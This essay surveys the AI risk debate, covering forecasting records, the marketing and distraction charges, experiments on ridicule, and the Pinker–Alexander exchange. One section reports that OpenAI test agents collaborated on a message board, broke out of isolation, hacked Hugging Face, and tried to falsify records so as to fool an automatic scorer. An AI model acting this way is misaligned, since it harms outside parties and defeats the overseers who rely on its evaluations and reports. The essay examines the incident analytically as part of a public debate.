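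In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) collected these remarks, along with one from 2019, and compared them with what followed. GPT-4 could count the trophies, and GPT-5 could do harder problems. In September 2026 an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that had carried a million-dollar prize since 2000. Aaronson had written in 2022 that people would know by the end of the decade whether language models could produce original mathematical proofs, and they knew more than three years early.

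Alexander is a little unfair to Pinker. He quotes Pinker's doubt about exponential improvement and leaves out "but it will improve". "Perhaps, though I doubt it" is also a mild forecast by the standards of this argument. Besides being larger, the later models learned by trial and error as well as from text, ran for longer on each problem, and operated inside software that let them act as agents. Someone who doubted in 2022 that size alone would be enough can therefore say that the claim was never tested.

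Pinker's doubts about the results were still wrong. There is also a case against his theory, though a weaker one. If there are "as many intelligences as there are goals and environments", as he holds, progress at one task needn't bring progress at others. But Alexander points out that the models best at translation are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, often without special training in either. The mathematical results don't test another of Pinker's arguments, that science can't move faster than its experiments however clever the scientist, because mathematicians don't need a laboratory.

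Aaronson explained how sensible people end up on opposite sides of such a question. He wrote that in February 2020, a serious person who saw the curve of Covid infections looked for the flaw in it because the conclusion seemed absurd. In March, the same person was buying supplies. He thought the February attitude was often better, at least for outsiders, because most predicted disasters fizzle. Laughing at a forecast because it sounds absurd is therefore usually reasonable, but it fails badly in the cases that matter most.

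### Who else was wrong

Like the mockers, respected forecasters underestimated AI progress. In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He found that superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, had underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. So did Todd, whom critics had accused of believing company hype.

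| What they forecast | Who | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
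| AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who foresaw the progress in mathematics, and Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". Todd also judges that events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in *AI 2027*, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts. titotal's objections to the arithmetic in *AI 2027* remain correct, but a reader who took them as a reason to expect slow progress would have predicted events less accurately than one who believed the story.

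Critics have often argued that people in the AI industry are the least trustworthy judges of it. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) argues that most of the industry's predictions have been wrong and that working in AI makes someone a less reliable commentator. Todd found nearly the opposite for the period he scored. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and anyone who assumed that their six-month predictions would take six to 18 months would have done well.

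Ball can point to other records. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five famous predictions by August 2026 and marked four as misses. Geoffrey Hinton had expected AI to make radiologists obsolete, Elon Musk had expected it to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Amodei and Altman had also been too early about programming and office work. The site picks the most prominent predictions, and the people who make those are probably overconfident more often than others. But Todd may also be biased, because he has spent years telling people to take AI seriously.

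Some forecasts were accurate. In a survey of forecasts for 2025, the median for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found only one large miss among the tests it covered, on a set of hacking problems, where the median was 20 points too low. Language models had also surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023, before the period Todd covers, according to the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. So mockers who expected little from AI were making a common mistake with more confidence than most, and expertise only partly protected people from it.

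The sceptics have so far been right about the economy. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd doesn't see one. People were using AI in 5.7 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, which is more than forecasters expected and refutes Pinker's remark about email, but AI has not come close to ending office work.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

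In his 2022 essay and his reply to Aaronson, Pinker also mocked the idea that machines might get out of control. He wrote that theorists imagine giving an AI some "preposterously generic single goal", such as curing cancer, and then "fret about the hilarious collateral damage that would ensue". Four years later, a company gave some AI agents a narrow goal, and there was collateral damage.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each one to work alone, without internet access. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. On 8 July one of these agents set up a message board that others soon found. Over the next five days about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. On 11 July they started to break into the systems of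 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and about 700 of them joined in.

These figures come from three outside researchers whom OpenAI invited to investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents had found a way to produce the right answers within hours, but they believed that the scorer would also check their methods and fail anyone who had cheated.

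In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI admits that the agents carried out the attack "for no improvement on evaluation score". It quotes one agent that, while working, described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and possibly risky, then added, "Yet goal solution." Another wrote that it should not do real harm to an outside company, and paused. A third agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

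OpenAI was slow to notice. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know what this meant. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company connected the alarm to the break-in the next day.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which decided what they could examine and could remove confidential details from their report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI had asked them to look only at the week of the attack. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They had so much to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents they considered unreliable. They probably missed things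 because of the restrictions, but there is little reason to doubt that the attack happened as described, since both OpenAI and its victim say it did.

Other cases soon came out. By mid-September, Anthropic had disclosed four break-ins by its agents and Meta had disclosed one, according to *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), an article in the left-wing magazine *The Nation*. Futrelle compared the reports to cockroaches, because where you see one there are usually more.

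### Was it only careless engineering?

In a *WIRED* interview that Moskovitz (2026) quotes, one critic responds by asking, "Can a bridge decide to collapse?" When a bridge falls down, people ask who built it so badly and who gave them a permit, not whether the bridge was ethical. On this view, a company that talks about models going rogue draws attention to the machine and away from the people who switched it on.

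The comparison is right about blame. OpenAI lowered the safeguards for this test, set impossible tasks and overlooked early signs, and it shouldn't be able to blame the agents for any of that. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, also blames the "eccentric way" a few companies build AI, and thinks progress could continue safely if they changed it.

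But an engineer can explain why a bridge fell without asking what it was trying to do, whereas the investigators couldn't explain why 700 agents had attacked an unrelated company until they read what the agents had written about the scorer. Unlike a bridge, the agents also often recognized that the attack was outside their task, and they joined it anyway.

In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, the security writer Zack Korman (2026) goes further and blames the people who worry about extinction. He discusses a breach on 18 June, when an OpenAI agent got into a data portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the government on 10 September by emailing Medicare's public address. Korman thinks the real danger looks like this. He argues that "doomers" define a superintelligence as something that can get past any security, conclude that security can't help, and rely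 entirely on giving machines the right goals, while nobody does the basic security work.

The email and OpenAI's missed signs in May are good examples of his point. But his description of the field is too narrow. Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, is best known for studying how to control an AI when nobody can trust its goals. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers also say that better security alone won't prevent similar attacks as agents become more capable.

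"Careless engineering" and "a machine acting against its operators' wishes" both accurately describe what happened. Russell had always worried about machines competently pursuing the wrong goal, and these agents pursued a test score with great persistence and some skill, so after July 2026 nobody could fairly call that worry science fiction.

Part of the mockery still holds, however. Pinker had laughed at the notion that an intelligent tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination", and the agents showed no sign of one. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". They tried to falsify the records of their own work, but mostly to get past an automatic scorer.

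### Are the warnings advertising?

The crude version of the marketing charge is that AI companies don't believe what they say. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about extinction. *I don’t believe AI will kill us all* (Tenbarge, 2026) then called apocalyptic statements a "tried-and-true way to build market hype" and to influence regulation.

A stronger version of the criticism doesn't require anybody to lie. A company that says its product might kill everyone is also saying that the product is enormously powerful, and outsiders can't easily check. Bender told the BBC that such warnings are part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power", as quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Nature's 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argues that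 governments that believe in an all-powerful machine will compete to have it. According to the editorial, that encourages investment, weakens the case for regulation, and lets a small group of executives and engineers dominate the discussion.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026), Philip Ball writes that the AI industry has spent years cultivating "the myth of super-smart men" whose inventions are beyond the rest of us, and that it now seems to believe the myth. If so, the companies can't defend themselves by proving that they are sincere, because believing in a product makes a salesman more convincing.

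That month, Alexander replied to all these charges. He first argued that experts with nothing to sell are worried too. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Yoshua Bengio, one of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, began campaigning about the danger in 2023. Some people also risked money to speak out. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares.

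Alexander's other main point is that company heads gave these warnings before they had companies. He supports it with a story about Amodei's years at OpenAI. Amodei feared a race between AI companies, and in 2017 he hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who drew up a plan for the companies to cooperate. According to Hedley, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept changing the subject to how to raise more money. Evidently, at least one person in charge didn't think of safety as a way to sell AI at the time.

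Company chiefs also disagree about AI's dangers, which casts doubt on the claim that warnings are good for business. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called the extinction debate a distraction (Fortune, *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction*, 2023). Yann LeCun, who now has a $3 billion AI company, isn't worried either.

Alexander's reply refutes the crude charge, as well as Ball's claim that the industry "imposed" the story of extinction on everybody else. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were telling that story years before the industry existed, and Ball himself mentions Bostrom's 2014 book.

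The reply is less effective against the stronger version of the criticism. Some of Alexander's independent witnesses are not very independent, since Hinton worked at Google for ten years, and Kokotajlo and Coxon formed at least some of their opinions inside the companies they left. *Nature* objects to the effects of warnings, which can start a race whatever the motives of the people who give them. Amodei, for example, was sincerely afraid of a race in 2017, and Anthropic is now one of the leaders in it.

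In the 2024 survey that Alexander uses to show how worried researchers are, they also predicted that a result that came in 2026 would take until about 2054. The survey is good evidence that they mean what they say about extinction, but this error makes it much weaker evidence that their estimates of the risk are accurate.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

The complaint about distraction has lasted longer than most of the others. In September 2026, Lennard argued in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that people offered a choice between apocalypse and redemption are being asked to ignore data centres and "AI war machines". Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* makes the argument more carefully, warning that fear of a rogue superintelligence "could distract regulators, the public and other AI researchers" from surveillance,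 disinformation and military misuse. This is a separate prediction for each of the three groups, and only the one about the public has been tested so far.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in 2024 for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 there and 1,500 in Britain, and the third had 4,800 Americans. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read five about harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that what the groups read would differ only in topic.

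Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely these were within ten years, and how serious they would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average rating compared with the control group. The last column gives the P value, the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually want it to be below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the P values because they were testing many hypotheses at once.

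| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
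| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Seriousness of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Seriousness of immediate harm | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines about extinction made people somewhat more worried about extinction, but not consistently less worried about anything else. In the first experiment, they also slightly raised concern about immediate harms. The only result that suggests distraction is a fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. Whatever they had read, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely.

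Hoes had no obvious wish to help the people who worry about extinction. She called their subject "sci-fi doom" in the announcement quoted in the LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*.

Her experiments measured what people think just after reading five headlines, so they can't show what years of such headlines do. They also leave out the editors who decide which headlines to print. Because a front page has limited space, stories about one worry can displace stories about another, even though readers can worry about both at once.

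Money and officials' time are limited in the same way, and Hoes and Gilardi measured neither. They asked some participants whether they supported policies on AI, but survey answers don't show how governments or donors spend their money and time. An institute with a fixed staff has to choose what to work on. Britain's renamed institute chose catastrophic risks over bias, as the critics had feared, but nobody has shown that talk of extinction was the reason. The effect on philanthropy is just as hard to judge, because it would take a separate study to find out whether donors to AI safety would otherwise have funded research on algorithmic bias or something unrelated, such as malaria nets.

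The best available evidence contradicts critics' claim that fear of extinction makes the public forget present harms. The claim that it draws money and political effort away from work on those harms is plausible but still needs testing.

### What no event has settled

None of this establishes the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts it above 10 percent within ten years. Hinton has said between 10 and 50 percent, and Kokotajlo says about 80. LeCun isn't worried. The break-in at Hugging Face is compatible with all of these opinions. Cotra, who investigated it, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Someone else could see the same agents as machines that spent days trying to cheat on a test they could already have passed. *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (2026), Lehmann's interview with the computer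 scientist, shows that he was still unconvinced in October.

Todd could score forecasts about benchmarks because there were many of them and the results kept arriving. If a weather forecaster gives a 10 percent chance of rain on a hundred days, anyone can check the forecasts by counting the days it rained. Forecasts of extinction can't be checked this way, because extinction can happen only once. If people are still here in 2036, someone who put the risk at one percent and someone who put it at 30 percent could both claim they were right, and if people are extinct, no one will be left to check.

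Critics sometimes treat this as a reason to drop the subject. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to the *Nature* editorial, also discusses a *Washington Post* article that called extinction by AI "a purely hypothetical risk". The risk is hypothetical, and would remain so until the extinction happened. The reply's title expresses the opposing principle that the bigger the possible disaster, the less evidence people should need before they look into it. Someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred and someone who puts it at one in two can both accept that principle, but it won't help them find out whose estimate is closer.

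## Does mockery change minds or harden them?

Nobody can check a forecast of extinction against a track record, so people who disagree about it can only try to persuade one another. Bender and Hanna expect ridicule to help, which is why they call it "praxis". Many of their targets think it only makes both sides more stubborn. Psychologists and communication researchers have tested both ideas, though on conspiracy theories, television satire and nanotechnology rather than on AI.

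### Experiments on ridicule

The experiment most favourable to ridicule comes from Hungary. In "Changing Conspiracy Beliefs through Rationality and Ridiculing" (2016), Gábor Orosz and colleagues randomly assigned 813 people to different messages meant to talk them out of conspiracy theories. One group received arguments against the theories, another received ridicule of the people who believe them, and a third received an appeal to sympathize with the people the theories accuse. Arguments and ridicule both reduced belief, while the appeal to sympathy had no effect. The messages also worked better on participants who thought the speaker was intelligent and competent.

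The effects were small, and the participants were ordinary members of the public, not people who had built careers or friendships around a conspiracy theory. The finding about competence also limits whom ridicule is likely to persuade. A listener who already admires Emily Bender may well take a joke about "doomers" as expert opinion, while a LessWrong user who reads the same joke on SneerClub probably thinks the writer is foolish.

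Christian Burgers and Britta Brugman's 2022 meta-analysis of dozens of experiments found that satirical news has at best a weak effect on people's opinions. A 2007 experiment by Robin Nabi, Emily Moyer-Gusé and Sahara Byrne, "All Joking Aside," suggests that this is partly because people discount a funny message as only a joke, even though they argue with it less than with a serious one.

People can also misread a joke to suit themselves. In 2009 Heather LaMarre and colleagues showed 332 people a clip of Stephen Colbert, a comedian who played a pompous conservative to make fun of conservatives. Liberals and conservatives found him equally funny, but the more conservative viewers were, the more likely they were to think he was only pretending to joke and meant what he said. Jokes leave their claims unstated, so people on each side can fill in the claim they prefer.

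The study closest to the argument about AI is "The 'Nasty Effect'" by Ashley Anderson and colleagues (2014), because it concerned the risks of a new technology that most people knew little about. They had 1,183 Americans read a balanced blog post about nanosilver, tiny silver particles added to consumer products. Some participants saw polite comments under the post, and others saw comments with insults. The insults pushed people who already supported nanotechnology and people who didn't further apart in how risky they thought it was, but didn't move readers in one direction overall. If the same happens with AI, a rude thread about extinction would widen the gap between the two sides without changing average opinion.

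The effect of rudeness also depends on who is being rude. James Druckman and colleagues (2019) studied Americans who watched uncivil political television. Viewers became more hostile to the other party when its channel was rude, but they also thought less of their own party when their own channel was rude. Jeremy Frimer and Linda Skitka (2018) likewise found that politicians who insult people lose approval even among their supporters. These findings count against the idea that mockery at least strengthens the mocker's own camp, though a podcast audience that came for the jokes may be more forgiving than a party's voters.

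These experiments give little support to the idea that contempt regularly makes people believe the opposite of what the mocker wants. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter (2019) looked for a "backfire effect", in which correcting people strengthens their mistaken belief. They found almost no sign of it across 52 issues and more than 10,000 people. But they used polite factual corrections, so their results can't rule out a backfire effect from ridicule.

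Nearly all of this research measures onlookers, and ridicule could affect its targets quite differently. Onlookers have little at stake, so they can change their minds without admitting it or keep quiet, as the "Jeer Pressure" experiments suggest. A researcher whose salary, friends and reputation depend on a belief would have to concede in front of the people mocking them. No experiment seems to have tested ridicule on such people, whether they worry about AI or make fun of those who do.

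### Two fields that rarely write together

Researchers who study AI's dangers have split into a safety community and an ethics community, and each has accused the other of ignoring what matters. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) tried to measure the split by looking at who writes papers with whom.

The researchers started with 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 keywords typical of safety and 102 typical of ethics, then used a language model to discard papers that only seemed relevant. This left 6,442 papers, split almost evenly between the two fields, including 609 that used both vocabularies.

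Roytburg and Miller's main measure is homophily, the share of co-authorship links that join two people from the same group. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, homophily was 83.1 percent. It would be about 50 percent if two groups of equal size chose collaborators at random. The few links between the groups depend on a small number of people. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 200 best-connected authors, homophily rose to 89.7 percent.

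Roytburg and Miller's definitions create a problem for the 83.1 percent figure. They define a pure safety author as someone whose papers contain only safety keywords, and a pure ethics author in the same way. Taken literally, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author could never have written a paper together, because the joint paper would make at least one of them mixed. So the figure must depend on how the study sorted mixed authors, who make up 51 percent of the network.

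Roytburg and Miller also linked papers that had an author in common, which avoids this difficulty. By that measure, homophily was 71.2 percent overall, but only 46.5 percent of links from safety papers led to other safety papers. The two fields are still more separate than they would be by chance, but "over four out of every five collaborations" overstates the separation.

None of this shows that ridicule caused the divide between the two fields. Co-authors usually meet in the same department or laboratory, and people who study bias in hiring software have different training from people who study whether a model lies. The two groups also attend different conferences and apply to different funders. Chemists and sociologists would also have high homophily, even though they rarely mock each other.

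Roytburg and Miller attribute the separation to ethicists' complaint that talk of extinction is a distraction and engineers' complaint that calls for justice are too vague to build into a system. Both complaints come in polite and rude versions, and counting co-authors can't distinguish the polite versions from the rude ones. To find out whether contempt matters, somebody would have to check whether collaboration fell after the worst public quarrels, such as the one over the pause letter in March 2023, and whether it fell more among people who took part.

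### Courteous people who did not agree

If mockery were the main thing keeping people apart, their views should move closer when everyone is polite. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, tried this with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It published the results in March 2024 as "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk".

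The institute recruited 22 people. Eleven were worried about AI, all of them specialists in the subject, and eleven were sceptical, most of them superforecasters. They read each other's arguments and discussed them at length, and researchers helped when they talked past each other. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent. Neither group had moved much towards the other.

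The institute had also asked them to look for cruxes, questions about the near future whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether, by 2030, METR or a similar organization would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, the participants expected the answer to narrow the 20-percentage-point gap between them by only about one point. The break-in at Hugging Face bears on that question, so it would be worth asking the same 22 people again.

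The two groups disagreed less about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance that AI would lead to extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40 percent. So the sceptics did not dismiss the danger, but they thought the world usually changes slowly and that an extraordinary claim about this century needed much stronger evidence. The worried group thought a machine more capable than people would be so unusual that the past was a poor guide. By the end, each side understood the other's position but still preferred its own.

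Other experiments suggest that argument can change minds. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and discuss it with a chatbot that answered their specific reasons. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the change lasted at least two months. But someone who thinks the Moon landings were faked usually has particular facts wrong, which a patient opponent can correct, whereas the 22 forecasters mostly agreed on the facts and differed over what to infer from them.

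In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) proposed that experts disagree partly because many have never encountered the arguments. He surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience, mostly academics, about their familiarity with certain ideas, including "instrumental convergence", the claim that machines with very different goals would all tend to seek things like resources and their own survival. In the detailed results, 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Field writes in his summary that just 21 percent had heard of it, which doesn't match those results. The participants least worried about AI were also the least familiar with these ideas.

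He found two clusters of opinion. People in one cluster think of AI as a tool, expect it to have no goals of its own, and believe they can turn it off if it misbehaves. People in the other think of future AI as an agent that will try to preserve itself and may escape control. The table shows how strongly different groups agreed with some of the statements, on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement).

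| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| People generally overstate the catastrophic risks | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AI off if it behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

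In the last two rows, respondents seem to take AI safety much more seriously than someone who knew the debate only from Twitter would probably expect. Only 17 percent of all respondents agreed that safety work wastes time, and people in industry rejected the idea more firmly than the safety researchers did. About 77 percent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe, although 43 percent also thought people overstate the risks.

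Field's survey is too small to support strong conclusions. He emailed 1,090 people and about one in ten replied, perhaps because the subject already interested them. At most about ten were safety researchers, and most of those came from a fellowship that Field himself belonged to. The link between ignorance and calm also doesn't show which came first, since people who become worried about AI have more reason to learn the vocabulary than people who think the worry is silly. The safety researchers, for their part, knew somewhat less about ordinary machine learning than the other groups.

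The forecasters are also a problem for Field's explanation, because the sceptics among them had spent weeks on the arguments and remained sceptical. Teaching experts what instrumental convergence means would probably change some minds, but it wouldn't end the disagreement.

So ridicule can't be the whole reason the two sides disagree, because they disagree nearly as much without it. But the institute paid this small group to listen, and most people can choose whether to read the other side at all. Ridicule could have much of its effect before they choose, by persuading them that there is nothing worth reading. The polite discussion also produced a list of the observations that would count for and against each side, which no joke has done. Karnofsky, one of the few prominent sceptics to change his mind, took about four years to do so and gave getting to know the experts as a reason.

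### Contempt from the safety side

People who worry about AI use insults too. In September 2026, *The Nation* ran David Futrelle's article on the break-ins under a headline about "AI risk deniers". The word "denier" comes from arguments about climate change and, before that, the Holocaust. It suggests that the facts are settled and that anyone who doubts them is dishonest or deluded.

Milder versions of this idea appear in research. In his 2021 paper "AI Risk Skepticism", Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99 percent, compared doubts about AI risk with other kinds of scientific scepticism and suggested ways to reduce those doubts. Field, who took his list of objections partly from Yampolskiy, compares the sceptics with people who delayed action on the climate, though he adds that too much alarm would also do harm.

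The comparison is poor because climate scientists have measured the warming and largely agree on its cause, while AI researchers are guessing about machines that nobody has built yet. The word is also wrong for a group that makes up 43 percent of the experts in Field's survey, rather than a handful of cranks. Futrelle had a better case on the narrower point, since some people kept denying that AI agents act against their operators' wishes after several agents had done so.

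In the 1940s C. S. Lewis gave the name "Bulverism" to the habit of assuming that an opponent is wrong and then explaining how he came to be so silly. People who say "doomer" do this when they treat a fear of AI as a mood or a substitute for religion. Yudkowsky's theory of sneer clubs can have the same effect, even though he admitted that bullies may be right. Anyone who decides that critics are bullies who enjoy landing hits can ignore everything they say. That is sensible with SneerClub, whose moderators have announced that they don't want a debate. But someone who dismissed su3su2u1 this way in 2014, after the joke about fan fiction, would have missed an accurate count of MIRI's papers.

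A polite way to avoid a critic's argument is to say that he hasn't done the reading. When Pinker debated Aaronson in 2022, some of Pinker's admirers in AI safety supposed that he had never come across the field's basic ideas. They had some reason to think so, because his joke about a lust for domination misses the point of instrumental convergence, which is that an AI could seek power as a means to other goals without any desire to dominate. But his other argument, that even a brilliant machine must wait for experiments, doesn't depend on that mistake.

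Many people in AI safety answer their critics. Alexander's reply to the theory that AI safety is a corporate plot gives plenty of evidence, including a survey in which 72 percent of AI researchers wanted more priority for safety research. He also wrote that such plots, if real, would be "incredibly dumb". A reader who believed the theory could have learned a lot from the post if they were willing to put up with being called credulous.

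### Pinker and Alexander

Steven Pinker's argument with one of the people he mocked, the longest recent exchange of its kind, began as a quarrel about manners. By 2026 he had been making fun of warnings of AI catastrophe for eight years. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him saying that parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities "jumped the shark" when they turned from preventing malaria to "seeding the galaxy with supercomputers". The blogger called him harsh but largely agreed with him.

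On 20 September 2026, Alexander challenged Pinker on Twitter to a debate because some of Pinker's recent social media posts had annoyed him. In another post that day, he accused Pinker of repeated personal attacks. According to Alexander, Pinker had said, or passed on other people's claims, that those worried about AI feared it because they were male, that their "unconventional lifestyles" made them untrustworthy, and that everyone should laugh them out of the room. Podcasters and debating societies then sent both men many offers to host the debate.

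Pinker replied on 26 September with an open letter in the magazine *Quillette*. He compared the challenge to a duel and said he would fire into the ground. He argued that formal debates reward the best insult and let the audience pick a winner for the wrong reasons. Malcolm Gladwell had opened the only one Pinker had done by calling Pinker's hair effeminate. Pinker suggested that bets on checkable predictions would be better. He also apologized, praised Alexander's brilliance and integrity, and denied ever having called him names.

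Pinker defended himself by saying he had attacked ideas, not people. That is a good distinction, but he hadn't always kept to it. In his 2023 remarks he wrote that people who worry about AI share "a bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with rationalists and effective altruists. This is a comment about a group of people and how they think, and a member such as Alexander could reasonably take it personally.

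In the letter, Pinker also set out four arguments against superintelligence that Alexander could answer. The first, which Pinker had already made to Aaronson in 2022, was that intelligence isn't a single quantity and can't replace experiments.

Alexander answered on 6 October. He conceded that live debates are bad for finding the truth, and said he had proposed one because California doesn't allow duels. He thought Pinker's writing on AI was "dishonorable". He promised to answer the arguments first and insult Pinker's honour afterwards. He also admitted he would enjoy reading Pinker's words aloud to him on stage and asking "Really?" after each sentence.

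On the first argument, Alexander said he needed no theory of intelligence to see that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will pass people. He granted that progress must level off eventually, but saw no reason for it to do so just below the human level. He also cited research on rats, monkeys and birds in which animals that do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which suggests that general ability isn't unique to humans.

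This is a strong answer to the claim that nothing can be more intelligent than people in general. It is a weaker answer to Pinker's point that knowledge requires experiments, and it leaves open whether an intelligent machine would want to harm anyone. Many sceptics would accept that machines will become cleverer than people but doubt that the machines would kill people.

Pinker (2026) replied on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which *Quillette* estimated would take 52 minutes to read, compared with eight for the first letter. He titled his opening section "Really? Really?" and began it with the ending of *AI 2027* in which a superintelligent AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. He pointed out that Alexander had helped to write *AI 2027* and had put the chance of extinction from AI between one in five and one in three.

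In September Pinker had started with the paperclip maximiser. The quarrel had at least led him to a fairer target in *AI 2027*, a forecast his opponent had put his name to. He was less fair about its date, joking that 2027 was only about six weeks away when the passage he quotes puts the killing in mid-2030.

Four days later the literary scholar Hollis Robbins published *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical verdict on the exchange in the novelist's voice. Robbins (2026) declared Pinker the winner by two and a half points to one, and complained that the two men had wasted their readers' time. She quotes Pinker as calling Alexander's probabilities "moods with decimal points", a more polished version of the SneerClub joke about joint probability. She also reports that he called concern about machine suffering "depraved".

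Her Rand observes that both men think AI is dangerous, and that both want to regulate it but not ban it. This comic summary shouldn't be taken too literally, since Robbins herself describes Alexander as seeing only two acceptable futures, one where alignment research succeeds and one where governments permanently forbid minds smarter than ours. But Pinker's position had more in common with Alexander's than either man's jokes suggested. *Quillette* had introduced Pinker's first letter with the words "The dangers of AI are real", and his second distinguished "AI safety", which he favoured, from "AI doom".

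Neither changed his mind about extinction. On 27 November Pinker was a guest on the podcast of Michael Shermer, who edits the magazine *Skeptic*. Introducing the episode in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, Shermer (2026) asked whether intelligence brings a desire for power and where the odds of extinction come from. Those were good questions, and Pinker had been asking them since 2018.

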